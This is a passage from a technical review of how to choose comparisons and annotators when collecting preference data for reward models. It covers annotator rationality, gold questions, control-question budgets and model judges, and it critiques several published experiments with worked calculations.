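The learner scores all $K$ queries against the same matrix, so the scores don't account for overlap between queries. Suppose the two weights have 10 and 9 units of information, and each query adds one unit to one or the other. A batch of 50 would go entirely to the second weight, giving a determinant of $10\times59=590$. Choosing the queries one at a time would divide them almost evenly and give $34\times35=1190$ (own arithmetic). A batch can also go largely to one annotator for the same reason. Updating $H$ after each selection within the batch would avoid much of this, and is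 possible because a query's expected contribution doesn't depend on its answer.

The matrix is still useful after the last query because it shows which reward estimates are uncertain. When choosing what the trained system should do, Liu and colleagues maximise a cautious lower estimate of the reward instead of the best guess. In their example with four possible actions, the training data never include the best action, and choosing by best guess leads to a loss that does not shrink with more data.

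### Why a less rational annotator can teach more

For a fixed comparison, a higher $\beta$ raises the factor $\beta^2$ but also makes the answer more predictable, which lowers the slope $\sigma'(\beta\Delta)$. The product $\beta^2\sigma'(\beta\Delta)$ peaks near $\beta=2.4/|\Delta|$, where the annotator chooses the better option about 92% of the time. The table gives the product for three annotators (own arithmetic).

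| Annotator | Gap 0.2 | Gap 1 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.045 |
| β = 2.4 | 1.36 | 0.44 | 0.004 |
| β = 6 | 6.40 | 0.09 | under 0.001 |

An annotator's mistakes carry information about the size of a gap. At a gap of 1, the annotator with $\beta=6$ errs about once in 400 answers. At a gap of 1.5, this annotator would still choose the better option almost every time, so the answers hardly distinguish the two sizes. The annotator with $\beta=2.4$ would go from choosing the better option 92% of the time to 97%, and the learner could detect that difference in far fewer answers.

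Barnett and colleagues found this effect in 2023, using a full belief about the weights instead of a single estimate. They calculated the most informative $\beta$ for many Gaussian beliefs about one gap. The most rational teacher was best when the belief was symmetric around zero or very broad, but a less rational teacher was better when the belief was narrow and clearly to one side of zero, because only the size of the gap remained to be learned. A learner that uses the whole belief avoids the mistake in the example with gaps of $-1$ and $3$.

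Barnett and colleagues then tested teacher selection on a simulated restaurant recommender. Each restaurant had scores for cleanliness and spiciness and a yes-or-no entry for vegan food, and the learner had to find the weights on these three features. There were 21 simulated teachers, with known $\beta$ evenly spaced from 0 to 4. At each of 100 steps, the program drew two restaurants at random and the learner chose which teacher to ask. They repeated the whole run 100 times, with new true weights each time.

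One active rule chose the teacher with the lowest expected squared error, and another chose the teacher with the lowest expected log loss. Both did better than always asking the most rational teacher, always asking the teacher with $\beta=1$, or asking a random teacher. The most informative $\beta$ fell during training. The learner first used highly rational teachers to establish which of two restaurants was better, then used less rational ones to measure by how much.

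The experiment doesn't support preferring people who often make mistakes, because it mostly compared teachers who were almost never wrong on a typical pair. The weights ranged from $-10$ to $10$ and two of the features from 1 to 10, so the gap between two random restaurants was typically about 30. At that gap, even the teacher with $\beta=0.2$ would choose the better restaurant 99.8% of the time, and the ideal $\beta$ would be 0.08, which is lower than any teacher's except the one who guessed (own arithmetic).

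### When the advantage disappears

The advantage of less rational annotators depends on knowing $\beta$. The scales of $\beta$ and $\theta$ are tied together, so an annotator who picks A 73% of the time might have $\beta=1$ and see a gap of 1, or have $\beta=2$ and see a gap of 0.5. Without outside knowledge of $\beta$, we can learn only the relative sizes of gaps from these mistakes. An annotator who errs more often on one comparison than on another probably sees a smaller gap in the first.

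The advantage also weakens when only the order of the options matters. Suppose the learner knows that a gap has size 1 but has no idea which option is better. One answer gives 0.16 bits about the order if $\beta=1$, 0.59 bits if $\beta=2.4$ and 0.98 bits if $\beta=6$ (own arithmetic). A higher $\beta$ is never worse for deciding which of the two displayed options is better, because it raises the chance of a right answer whichever option is better.

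Learning the order of options that nobody has compared is more complicated because it depends on how the features trade off, but flawless annotators can still reveal it. In the two-dimensional picture, each of their answers rules out every $\theta$ on one side of a line through the origin. Enough different lines fix the direction of $\theta$, and therefore the ranking of all responses. Only the length of $\theta$ remains unknown, and it doesn't affect any ranking.

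Many uses of a reward model need only a ranking. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) argues that annotation should favour the comparisons most informative about rank, because developers train reward models to put responses in the right order. Reinforcement learning also uses the relative sizes of rewards, but their overall scale matters little. In the standard objective in Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey, the best policy depends on the reward divided by a penalty weight, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving that weight. By contrast, Barnett and colleagues measured how well the learner recovered the reward weights, including their scale. The benefit of less rational teachers would probably have been smaller if they had measured ranking accuracy instead.

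A learner that can choose the comparison as well has even less need of them. The contribution $\beta^2\sigma'(\beta\Delta)zz^\top$ stays exactly the same if $\beta$ becomes 2.5 times as large and $z$ becomes 2.5 times as small, because $\beta z$ and $\beta\Delta$ do not change. An annotator with $\beta=6$ can therefore replace one with $\beta=2.4$ if the pool contains a correspondingly closer comparison. Less rational annotators have a real advantage only when the comparison is fixed or the pool has no suitable close ones. (Price can be another reason to ask them.)

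In Liu and colleagues' model, a non-lawyer sees the same reward as a lawyer, only with more noise. Their version of the result supports asking the non-lawyer to compare answers of clearly different quality and the lawyer to compare answers of similar quality. They also draw from it the suggestion that a developer should not rely only on lawyers for questions about law, because people from other fields can provide valuable insights. That may well be true, but it does not follow from the theorem, because non-lawyers in the model have no insight that lawyers lack.

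### Results in simulation and on PRISM

Liu and colleagues' main simulation had 10,000 comparisons in five categories, 20 annotators and five reward weights. Each annotator's $\beta$ in each category was a random number between 0 and 2. The error was the average distance between the estimated and true $\theta$ after 1,000 queries.

They also tested the method on the PRISM comparisons, where it selected 5,000 training queries and chose among 14 groups of annotators. Each PRISM prompt comes with two to four responses that a person has scored. The trained reward model picked the response it rated highest for each prompt (best-of-N selection), and the average human score of these picks measures how useful the model is. The table gives both sets of results.

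| What the learner chooses | Simulation error, one query at a time | Simulation error, batches of 100 | PRISM score, batches of 50 | PRISM score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison and annotator | 1.25 | 1.35 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Comparison only | 1.48 | 1.46 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Annotator only | 2.16 | 2.21 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Neither (random) | 3.30 | 3.32 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

In simulation, choosing the comparison brought most of the improvement. Differences in precision can be converted into numbers of answers using the generalised variance, the determinant of the estimate's covariance matrix. With five weights, it should shrink in inverse proportion to the fifth power of the number of answers. On this basis, 1,000 queries with annotator and comparison chosen jointly gave as precise an estimate as about 1,500 with chosen comparisons but random annotators, 3,400 with chosen annotators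 but random comparisons, or 8,000 with both random. In batches of 100, choosing the annotator as well as the comparison helped less, and 1,000 jointly chosen queries were equivalent to about 1,120 with random annotators (own arithmetic).

The errors in the table are hard to reconcile with these variances. If the ellipsoid had equal axes, its reported volume would imply an error of about 0.2 for the joint method, but the error in the table is 1.25. Setting every weight to zero would give an error of 1.12, the length of the true $\theta$ (own arithmetic). The figures are therefore better for comparing the methods than for judging how accurate the learned reward was.

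The simulation also provides little evidence about less rational annotators. At the true reward, the average gap $\Delta$ was about 0.27 and the largest possible gap was 1.55. With $\beta$ below 2, the product $\beta\Delta$ would rarely reach 2.4 (own arithmetic), so the most rational annotator in a category was nearly always the most informative. None of the six methods Liu and colleagues compared always asks the most rational annotator, and none chooses the comparison first and then the best annotator for it. Either rule might have done almost as well here as choosing the two jointly.

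In another simulation, the learned policy was better when $\beta$ ranged from 0 to 3 than when it ranged from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the wider choice of annotators, but average rationality also tripled, which alone would have improved the result.

The pattern was different on PRISM, where choosing only the comparison scored lower than random selection at both batch sizes, and choosing only the annotator helped at just one. The joint method scored highest at both sizes, ahead of random selection by 1.0 points in batches of 50 and 0.5 in batches of 100. Batch size should not affect random selection, yet its score differed by almost 0.6 points between the two sizes. Liu and colleagues report that the joint method's leads are statistically significant, but their runs are repeated random splits of one dataset, so they are not independent samples.

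Results on RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons with a designated better answer, favour the joint method more clearly. It was the most accurate method on eight of nine test sets with batches of 50, and on seven with batches of 100. On the easy chat comparisons, it ordered 91% correctly with batches of 50, against 79% for random selection. On the coding comparisons, it ordered only 56% to 63% correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

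The PRISM setting is also far from the conditions of the theory. Its 3,072 features come from the language model Gemma-7b-it. Each query adds information in only one direction, so $H$ cannot cover all the features until the 3,072nd answer, 61% of the way through the budget of 5,000. Even the full budget provides fewer than two answers per weight. With so few, some $\theta$ usually reproduces every answer, and then making $\theta$ longer always improves the fit. The software's limit on that length will therefore affect the estimated gaps, and through them the choice of annotator.

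### Whose answers the PRISM experiment used

In PRISM, participants scored the responses in their own conversations with chatbots. Each comparison therefore has an answer from a member of one group, but the algorithm may select any of the 14 groups. Liu and colleagues do not explain how they obtained an answer when no one in the selected group had rated the conversation.

There are three plausible ways to run such an experiment. If the learner could select only recorded combinations, choosing a comparison would also fix the group, so it could not choose the annotator separately. If the learner received the recorded answer whichever group it selected, its choice would change the $\beta$ attached to the answer but not the answer itself. Finally, the program could have generated missing answers from the fitted error model, which would test the method under its own assumptions. Liu and colleagues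 do write that the preference follows their model's distribution, though this may only restate the assumption behind the fit.

The experiment would not show in any of these cases that asking a different group of people produces a more useful answer. To show that, several groups would have to answer the same comparisons, so that the learner's choice of group determined which real answer it received.

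Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in another experiment by using three language models as annotators, since a language model can answer any comparison on request. They took the comparisons from two public preference datasets, Anthropic's and UltraFeedback, and the joint method again had the highest accuracy. However, they required each model's five $\beta$ values, one per category, to add up to 10. This assumes that all three models have the same average reliability, so the method could not detect that one was better overall.

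### Reliability estimated in advance

The algorithm needs every $\beta$ before it starts. For PRISM, Liu and colleagues estimated $\beta$ and $\theta$ together from existing comparisons, then kept $\beta$ fixed while the algorithm selected queries to estimate $\theta$ again. On the first topic they had set every group's $\beta$ to 1, so the algorithm could only pick among the groups at random. In the experiment with language models, they first fitted a reward to the original data and used it to estimate each model's $\beta$. The budget of 5,000 does not include the answers used for these estimates. A new project would have to collect such answers first, and those answers would already provide an estimate of the reward.

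To see how errors in $\beta$ affect selection, Liu and colleagues ran simulations that added a random amount to each true value, between 0 and a maximum of 1, 2 or 3. The method remained stable. This is a mild test because the errors only increase $\beta$. By my calculation, if 20 annotators have true values between 0 and 2, the one with the highest perturbed value would have a true $\beta$ of about 1.66 on average even with a maximum of 3, compared with 1.90 for the annotator who is truly best.

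Underestimating $\beta$ could do more harm. At small gaps the score grows with $\beta^2$, so estimating an annotator's $\beta$ at 0.5 instead of 1.9 divides the score by about 14 (own arithmetic). The learner would stop asking this person, and with $\beta$ fixed it could never correct the mistake. Liu and colleagues describe the perturbation for selection only. Also using the inflated $\beta$ values in the fit would make the estimated weights too small.

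Liu and colleagues leave updating the annotator model during selection to future work. A simple way to do it would be to refit $\beta$ and $\theta$ together from time to time, for instance with the EM method of Shejole and colleagues. The score could also include uncertainty about $\beta$. With unknown reliabilities, the contribution of a query becomes

$$\sigma'(\beta_j\Delta)\,vv^\top,$$

where the vector $v$ contains $\beta_jz$ in the positions for the reward weights, $\Delta$ in the position for annotator $j$ and zeros for everyone else. A comparison with no gap has $\Delta=0$ and so gives no information about the annotator, while a clear gap gives some as long as the answer is not a foregone conclusion.

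A learner that maximises the determinant of this larger matrix gives queries credit for making its estimates of the annotators more precise, even when this doesn't improve the reward estimate. To give credit only for improving the reward estimate, the learner can divide this determinant by the determinant of the annotators' block. Both versions require fixing the common scale first, for example by setting one annotator's $\beta$ to 1, because otherwise the full determinant is zero for every set of queries.

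## Dividing the budget between testing annotators and learning the reward

Knowing more about an annotator helps the learner weight the answers that person has already given and choose whom to ask next. But every query that tests an annotator takes the place of one that could have taught the learner more about the reward, so the learner has to decide which tests to use, how many, and when.

### Three ways to test an annotator

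The most direct test of an annotator is a gold comparison, one whose correct answer is already known. An expert has to supply that answer beforehand, and the annotator's response gives the learner no new information about the reward.

The learner can also give the same comparison to several annotators and see who agrees with whom. This needs no answer key, and each answer still gives information about the options. The third method is to pick a comparison whose outcome the reward model already predicts with confidence, and use that prediction as the answer key.

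The table applies each test to Gita, the new annotator who is equally likely to be 95% or 55% accurate. Asking her about a comparison that the reward model considers 50/50 would yield 0.189 bits about the reward, and the second column shows how much of that the learner loses by testing her instead. In the repeated comparison, a colleague with 80% accuracy has already answered. In the last test, the reward model is 95% sure of the answer. The figures are my own calculations.

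| Test | Reward information lost, in bits | Learned at once about Gita, in bits | Learned per bit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold comparison | 0.189 | 0.172 | 0.91 |
| Repeated comparison | 0.066 | 0.046 | 0.70 |
| Confident prediction | 0.151 | 0.125 | 0.83 |

Gold comparisons give the best rate if the expert's time isn't counted. The expert's time adds less to the cost of each test as more annotators take the same test. If an answer key costs as much as ten answers and 100 annotators take the test, the key adds the cost of a tenth of an answer to each test.

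Repeated comparisons can measure accuracy without any key, provided that at least three people take part. If every comparison has a fixed right answer and annotators err independently, the rate $a_{jk}$ at which annotators $j$ and $k$ agree satisfies

$$2a_{jk}-1=(2\eta_j-1)(2\eta_k-1).$$

Suppose Kim and Leo agree on 74% of comparisons, Kim and Mia on 66%, and Leo and Mia on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $(2\eta-1)^2=0.64$, where $\eta$ is Kim's accuracy, so she is 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% for Leo and 70% for Mia. Kim and Leo's agreement rate alone would not determine their accuracies, because two people who are each about 85% accurate would also agree about 74% of the time.

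The method needs many shared comparisons, because with only 20, each agreement rate has a standard error of about ten percentage points. By my calculation, if Leo and Mia happened to agree on 52% instead of 62%, the formula would put Kim's accuracy above 100%. The method also gives higher accuracy estimates to people who share a mistake and lower ones to anyone with a sincere minority view.

Developers can also test annotators for consistency, for instance by asking one person the same question twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and leaned in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that much current practice mistakes noise for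 human values. That may be right, but the size of the shift also shows that filtering removes more than random error. If the removed annotators lean a different way on harm, filtering has changed whose views the reward represents.

Testing annotators against the reward model's confident predictions is only as reliable as the model. If the model's stated confidence on a set of comparisons is 95% but only 80% of its predictions are right, an annotator with 95% accuracy and independent errors will agree with it 77% of the time. A learner that trusts the stated confidence will then estimate the annotator's accuracy at 80%. An annotator who makes the same mistakes as the model will appear perfect (own arithmetic).

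All three tests need a balanced set of right answers. Ipeirotis (2011) describes a worker who labelled almost every website G, and so was right on 99.9% of the G sites but only 0.8% of the X sites. On a test in which nine sites in ten are G, this worker would score 90% without looking at any of them (own arithmetic). Similarly, an annotator who always picks the left option would score well on comparisons if the better option is usually on the left.

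### How difficult a gold comparison should be

Two annotators with rationalities of 3 and 5 choose the better option 95% and 99% of the time when the reward gap is 1. At a gap of 3, the first makes about one mistake in 8,100 answers and the second about one in three million, so telling them apart would take too many comparisons to be practical. The most informative gap is about 0.6, where they are right 86% and 95% of the time. Telling which is which with a 5% risk of error either way takes about 100 gold comparisons at that gap and about 160 at a gap of 1 (own arithmetic).

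If it takes 100 questions to find a difference between two annotators, the difference may not be worth finding. It matters if the learner will use them mainly to compare options that are close in reward, but either annotator will do when the gap is wide.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend gold comparisons that have a near-certain answer and look like the rest of the work. They are concerned with effort, and describe each annotator by a level of commitment, from random clicking to full attention. An easy question exposes someone who isn't reading. Ranking the careful readers also requires some items of moderate difficulty.

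To find easy items in bulk, Liu, Cai and colleagues score the whole pool with a reward model and keep the comparisons on which its prediction is furthest from 50%. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model matched the human label on over 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. Some confident predictions are still wrong, and they suggest that experts check the candidates.

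They also ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants. It compared gold comparisons chosen this way with instructed questions, which tell the annotator to pick a particular option. For each type, they split annotators into those who got every test question right and those who missed at least one, then compared the two groups' accuracy on ordinary comparisons. The gap in accuracy was larger when the test questions were gold comparisons. People can spot an instructed question without reading anything else carefully, so passing it shows less about their other answers.

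Annotators who know that a test decides their bonus may adjust to it. If an annotator's effort is fixed, the chance of a wrong result falls exponentially with the number of questions. But a more accurate test also lets an annotator work just hard enough to pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that when annotators do this, the variance of the pass-or-fail result falls only as $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ for $n$ gold questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 then reduces the variance by a factor of about 2.4 (own arithmetic). They recommend a few tens of gold questions, up to a hundred, partly because annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

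### How many control questions are enough

A hundred gold questions is more than many crowd workers will answer in total. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, asked how to divide a fixed workload of $\ell$ questions per worker between $k$ control questions, which have known answers, and $\ell - k$ target questions.

The answers in their study are numbers, such as prices. In the simplest model, a worker's answer is the true value plus a personal bias plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The two-stage method estimates each worker's bias from the control questions, subtracts it from that worker's other answers and averages the results. If $r$ workers answer each target question, the expected squared error is

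$$\frac{\sigma^2}{r}\left(1+\frac1k\right).$$

More control questions make the bracket smaller, but they leave fewer answers for the targets and so reduce $r$. The error is smallest when $k$ is close to $\sqrt{\ell}$. For 100 questions per worker, the exact optimum is 9 control questions. Using 3 instead would raise the error by 13%, and using 30 by 21% (own arithmetic), so a moderate misjudgement does little harm.

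The optimal number of control questions rises to about $\sqrt{2\ell}$ when workers differ in how noisy they are, and to about $\sqrt{3\ell}$ when they differ in both bias and noise. With 40 judgments per annotator, as in the reading-difficulty data, the three versions of the rule give 5, 7 and 8 control questions (own arithmetic). Liu, Steyvers and Ihler also show that, at the optimum, the remaining uncertainty about the workers lowers accuracy as much as losing another $k$ answers per worker. Using 9 of every 100 answers for testing therefore gives the same accuracy as 82 answers per worker would if the biases were known.

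A joint method needs fewer control questions because it also learns about workers from their answers to the targets. With $n$ targets, $n$ workers and $\ell$ questions per worker, the optimal number of control questions per worker is about $\ell/\sqrt n$. For 100 questions per worker and 10,000 targets, that is one control question, which is just enough to show whether the whole crowd guesses too high or too low.

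This saving depends on a correct error model. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated biased workers and fitted a model that assumed no bias. The joint method then needed control questions for almost half the workload, and it still did much worse than the two-stage method, whose optimum still matched the theoretical prediction. They also tested the simplest model on two real datasets, in which 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items and 386 people predicted the point differences of 245 American football games. The predicted optimum fitted the football data well. It was too low for the price data, though the resulting loss was small.

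Whether this carries over to comparisons is less certain. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers pointed out that it deals with continuous quantities, not categorical judgments. Some of it should still hold. The square root arises because testing uses up the budget in proportion to $k$ while the loss from misjudging annotators shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, and the same trade-off exists when the learner uses its estimates to weight votes. But the constant in front of the square root could be quite different. The theory for more general models also assumes many answers to every target, whereas reward learning often has one answer per comparison.

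The joint result supports the finding from the Crowd-BT simulations that a few gold answers per person were enough to fix the direction of the ranking. But reward models are always somewhat wrong, and the test with the wrong error model suggests keeping more gold comparisons than the joint formula prescribes. Both formulas also give every worker the same number of tests, whereas a learner that selects annotators can stop testing someone who has already failed.

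### When a test pays for itself

Suppose Gita's only alternative is an annotator known to be 70% accurate. Each answer to an open comparison yields 0.119 bits from that annotator and 0.189 bits from Gita, so without a test the learner should ask Gita.

A gold question gives up those 0.189 bits now. Gita passes with a probability of 75%. Her expected accuracy then rises from 75% to 80%, and each later answer yields 0.285 bits. If she fails, her expected accuracy drops to 59%, and the learner switches to the alternative. The average yield of each later question is therefore

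$$0.75\times0.285+0.25\times0.119=0.243\text{ bits}.$$

The gain is 0.055 bits per question, so four later questions make up for the information the learner gave up to run the test. The test is valuable only because the learner can replace the annotator. If nobody else were available, a failed test would not change whom the learner asks.

The same calculation shows when to test her again. The table assumes that she has passed every test so far (own arithmetic).

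| Tests passed | Expected accuracy | Yield of an open comparison, in bits | Later questions needed for another test to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0.189 | 4 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.285 | 6 |
| 2 | 85% | 0.389 | 10 |
| 3 | 88% | 0.485 | 19 |

Each further test is less worthwhile, because it takes the place of an answer from an annotator the learner now rates more highly, and its result is less likely to change which annotator the learner chooses.

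These figures are based on open comparisons that are unrelated 50/50 questions, so Gita's ordinary answers give no evidence about her accuracy. When a shared reward connects the comparisons, her ordinary answers do give such evidence, and gold questions are worth less. The figures also include only the effect of a test result on which annotator to ask. The result can also change how much weight Gita's earlier answers get, so gold questions are worth more if she has already given many answers.

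Testing early is better than testing late because more answers are still to come. The simplest schedule is a pilot phase in which everyone answers the same gold questions before the real work. This is easy to run, but it gives poor annotators as many test questions as good ones. With four gold questions, stopping at the first wrong answer would reduce the average number of tests for a person with 55% accuracy from four to two, but it would also exclude 19% of people with 95% accuracy (own arithmetic).

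Reducing the share of the budget spent on tests over time, for example by halving $\gamma$ as suggested for Crowd-BT, suits a fixed group of annotators. It is less suitable when people join halfway through, because a newcomer who will answer 40 questions is worth testing even late in the project. The share should therefore depend on how many more questions each person is likely to answer.

Neither schedule notices if a good annotator gets tired or stops trying once the tests are over. Continuous testing does. Suppose a reliable annotator starts guessing about once in every 1,000 questions and goes on until a test exposes it. If a share $s$ of questions are tests, a guesser lasts for $2/s$ questions on average, because half of the guesses on gold questions are right. Counting tests and guesses as wasted answers, the loss per question is

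$$s+\frac{2}{1000\,s},$$

which is smallest when $s$ is about 4.5%. At that rate, an annotator with 95% accuracy who never stopped trying would still fail a test about every 450 questions (own arithmetic). So a single failure late in a project should lead to more tests, not to dismissal. A reasonable schedule combines a few early tests for every newcomer with a low rate of testing for as long as the person stays.

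### Planning several questions ahead

The value of a test can depend on the tests that might follow it. Suppose the alternative to Gita is now Hugo, who is known to be 80% accurate and yields 0.278 bits per answer. If Gita passes one test, she is only slightly better than Hugo. A single test raises the expected yield from 0.278 to 0.283 bits, so it takes 56 later questions to make up for the one used on the test. If she passes two tests, her yield rises to 0.389 bits. Testing her up to twice, and returning to Hugo at the first failure, is expected to yield more information than asking only Hugo even with just ten questions left, including the tests (own arithmetic). A learner that judges each test by itself would not start testing her even with 50 questions left.

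Finding such plans requires treating data collection as one long decision problem, as Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016) do for ranking in *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*. They use Crowd-BT's error model with a budget of $T$ comparisons. The state is the current belief about the items and workers, and an action is a choice of two items and one worker. The goal is to maximize the expected accuracy of the final ranking, measured as the share of item pairs in the right order. They object that Crowd-BT's information score has no such clearly defined objective.

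The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of answers, which made the exact solution computable for at most four items. The practical method is an approximated knowledge gradient. For every possible query, it calculates how much the expected ranking accuracy would improve if the next answer were the last, then chooses the query with the largest improvement. It runs fast enough because it replaces the belief after each answer with a simpler distribution that has the same averages and spread. The best ranking then comes from giving each item a single number and sorting by it.

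This shortcut removes the planning that motivated it. The ranking depends on beliefs about the items, so an answer that reveals something only about the worker scores zero. The method therefore never uses a gold question, although it updates its belief about a worker after every answer. In a simulation with 15 workers, it assigned more comparisons to the more reliable ones.

Chen, Jiao and Lin compared the method with random selection and Crowd-BT, using simulated workers with an average accuracy of 80%. The method did best with both 10 and 100 items, mainly at small budgets. With 100 items, Crowd-BT did worse than random selection, which they attribute to the difficulty of balancing testing workers and using them. But they ran Crowd-BT with $\gamma=1$, although its designers had recommended 5 to 10, which put Crowd-BT at a disadvantage.

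They also used 7,898 reading-difficulty comparisons by 217 workers. Their method was more accurate at small budgets, but Crowd-BT eventually reached similar accuracy. The method is also slow, which is a problem because crowd workers do not like to wait. Choosing one query took 41 seconds with 100 items and 50 workers, so by my calculation 500 queries would take almost six hours at that rate.

Active teacher selection, the method of Freedman and colleagues, does look several steps ahead, and it adds prices and the option of asking nobody. In their framework, the hidden utility bandit, each kind of item has a utility that the learner never observes. At every step, the learner either picks a source, which supplies a random item and its utility, or pays a teacher to compare two items. The goal is to collect as much utility as possible, with later steps counting less. Before each decision, the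 algorithm simulates many possible sequences of future choices and outcomes, then takes the action with the best average result.

In the main experiment, a program recommends conferences to a student. Three conferences publish different mixtures of applied, benchmark and theoretical papers, and three professors can say which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. The professors have rationalities of 0, 0.01 and 50. They charge nothing, but each question uses up a day on which the program could have recommended a conference. Freedman and colleagues ran each algorithm 25 times for 1,000 steps on each of 20 such problems. They drew the comparisons at random, so the program chose only when to ask and which professor to ask.

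Active teacher selection collected the highest discounted utility and learned the most accurate relevance scores. It asked professors sparingly at the start and occasionally until the end. The fixed-schedule alternatives explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning. With 100 or 200 steps, they found the best conference about as often as active teacher selection but collected less utility along the way. A version of the algorithm that chose when to ask, but was assigned a professor at random, usually failed to identify the best conference.

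Two features of the design favour active selection. First, the fixed-schedule learners had to rely on the professor with a rationality of 0.01. In the paper's example, where the relevance scores are 8, 5 and 1, this professor picks the better kind of paper at most 52% of the time. Second, the discount of 1% per step puts 87% of the total weight on the first 200 steps (own arithmetic). A learner that explores at random for that long can hardly score well, even if its final estimate is good.

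The advantage must have come mostly from finding the one competent professor and choosing the right moments to ask. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the middle professor's mistakes can help to measure utility gaps, but this can't explain the result, because with the same numbers it would take more than 100,000 of this professor's answers to tell a gap of 1 from a gap of 3 (own arithmetic).

The planner is also given every teacher's rationality, so there is no reason for it to test anyone. Freedman and colleagues note that it could be made to estimate unknown rationalities as well, but this would make the computation harder. The knowledge gradient does learn about annotators, but it looks only one answer ahead, which is less far than active teacher selection looks. The plan to test Gita twice before relying on her requires both learning about annotators and looking more than one answer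 ahead.

### Prices and the choice not to ask

Freedman and colleagues study monetary costs more directly in a simulated vaccine trial, where medical tests serve as the teachers. A symptom survey costs \$1.20, an antigen test \$42 and a laboratory test \$62, with accuracy rising with price. The learner has to find the best of three options, two vaccines and no vaccine, while keeping infections low. Active teacher selection found the best vaccine while using few expensive tests. An algorithm that vaccinated at random and never tested anyone collected slightly more utility on average, but it never learned which vaccine was better.

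The prices of the tests have little influence here because a step spent on any test also gives up a vaccination, which is worth 7.5 units of utility for the better vaccine. In the same units, the survey costs 0.006 and the laboratory test 0.31. For a comparison between cough and fever, which are 2.5 apart in utility, the survey gives about seven times as much information per unit of price as the laboratory test. Once the lost vaccination is added to the price, the laboratory test gives seven times as much per unit as the survey (own arithmetic).

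Collecting comparisons for a language model is different because asking an annotator does not usually delay anything as valuable, so the price of the answer is most of the cost. The learner can divide each query's score by its price, and stop when the best remaining answer is worth less than it costs. Freedman and colleagues also tried charging for the professors' answers in the conference problem. As prices rose, the algorithm asked less, took longer to identify the best conference, and did slightly worse overall.

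### Dividing labels between people and model judges

Language models used as annotators make the price differences extreme. Suppose a specialist charges \$2 per comparison and is right 90% of the time, while a model judge costs one cent and is right 75% of the time. The judge provides 71 times as much information per dollar (own arithmetic), so choosing annotators by score divided by price would send almost every comparison to the judge.

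That calculation treats the judge's mistakes as independent, but a judge tends to repeat the same mistake on similar comparisons. More answers then make the learner more confident without making the learned reward more accurate.

A simpler task than reward learning shows how far cheap answers can go. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new model's responses to the old one's. The judge answers $N$ comparisons and people answer $n$ of the same ones. The developer takes the judge's average and corrects it by the difference between the people and the judge on the shared comparisons. If the correction has the best weight, the variance of the result is proportional to

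$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{n}+\frac{\rho^2}{N},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of answers. If people and the judge agree 75% of the time and each option wins about half the comparisons, $\rho$ is 0.5. The first term then limits the saving to 25% of the human answers, even if the judge is free.

At the prices above, the best plan has the judge answer about 8 comparisons for every one a person answers, and it costs 19% less than using people alone. With 90% agreement between the judge and people, the best ratio is 19 to 1 and the saving is 57% (own arithmetic). The judge's agreement with people therefore matters far more than whether it costs one cent or two. A reward model estimates many quantities at once, and agreement will differ between them, so no single ratio will suit every kind of comparison.

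People's answers are most valuable where the judge is systematically wrong, and a small audit can find those cases. Suppose a fifth of comparisons are between a short correct response and a long incorrect one, and the judge is right on only 20% of these but 90% of the rest. A specialist with 90% accuracy re-answers 50 comparisons chosen at random. The specialist will disagree with the judge on about 7 of the 10 short-versus-long comparisons and 7 of the other 40 (own arithmetic). The audit costs \$100, which would buy 10,000 answers from the judge, but those answers would not reveal the problem.

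The pattern is visible only if someone sorts the comparisons by type or the error model gives the judge a separate accuracy for each type. With a single accuracy, the learner would register only that the judge disagrees with the specialist 29% of the time. It would then give less weight to all the judge's answers, including the good ones, and keep requesting answers on the difficult type, where the judge is usually wrong.

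The gold selection by Liu, Cai and colleagues reverses this division of work, with the model proposing easy comparisons and experts confirming them. Building a test for human annotators this way takes little expert time. It would be a poor way to test a model judge, because the same comparisons will be easy for a judge that resembles the reward model. To test a model judge, the experts' time is better spent on a random sample, plus extra comparisons of any type on which the judge and the people have already disagreed.

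## Over-reliance on a few annotators

The selection rules described so far all deliberately send more queries to annotators who seem better, which can leave a few people, or even one, answering nearly all of them. Sometimes early luck leads the learner to rely on the wrong people. Even when it finds the best annotators, their personal leanings affect the learned reward, with few other answers to offset them.

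### How a learner drops a good annotator

A greedy learner always asks the annotator with the highest estimated accuracy. Suppose it can choose between Nora, who is right 90% of the time, and Omar, who is right 70% of the time. It starts with a Beta(4, 1) belief about each one's accuracy, with a mean of 80%. It checks every answer against a known correct one and asks Nora when the estimates are equal. The table shows eight queries in which Nora happens to make two mistakes (own arithmetic).

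| Query | Annotator | Answer | New estimate for Nora | New estimate for Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nora | wrong | 67% | 80% |
| 2 | Omar | right | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | Omar | wrong | 67% | 71% |
| 4 | Omar | wrong | 67% | 63% |
| 5 | Nora | wrong | 57% | 63% |
| 6 | Omar | right | 57% | 67% |
| 7 | Omar | right | 57% | 70% |
| 8 | Omar | right | 57% | 73% |

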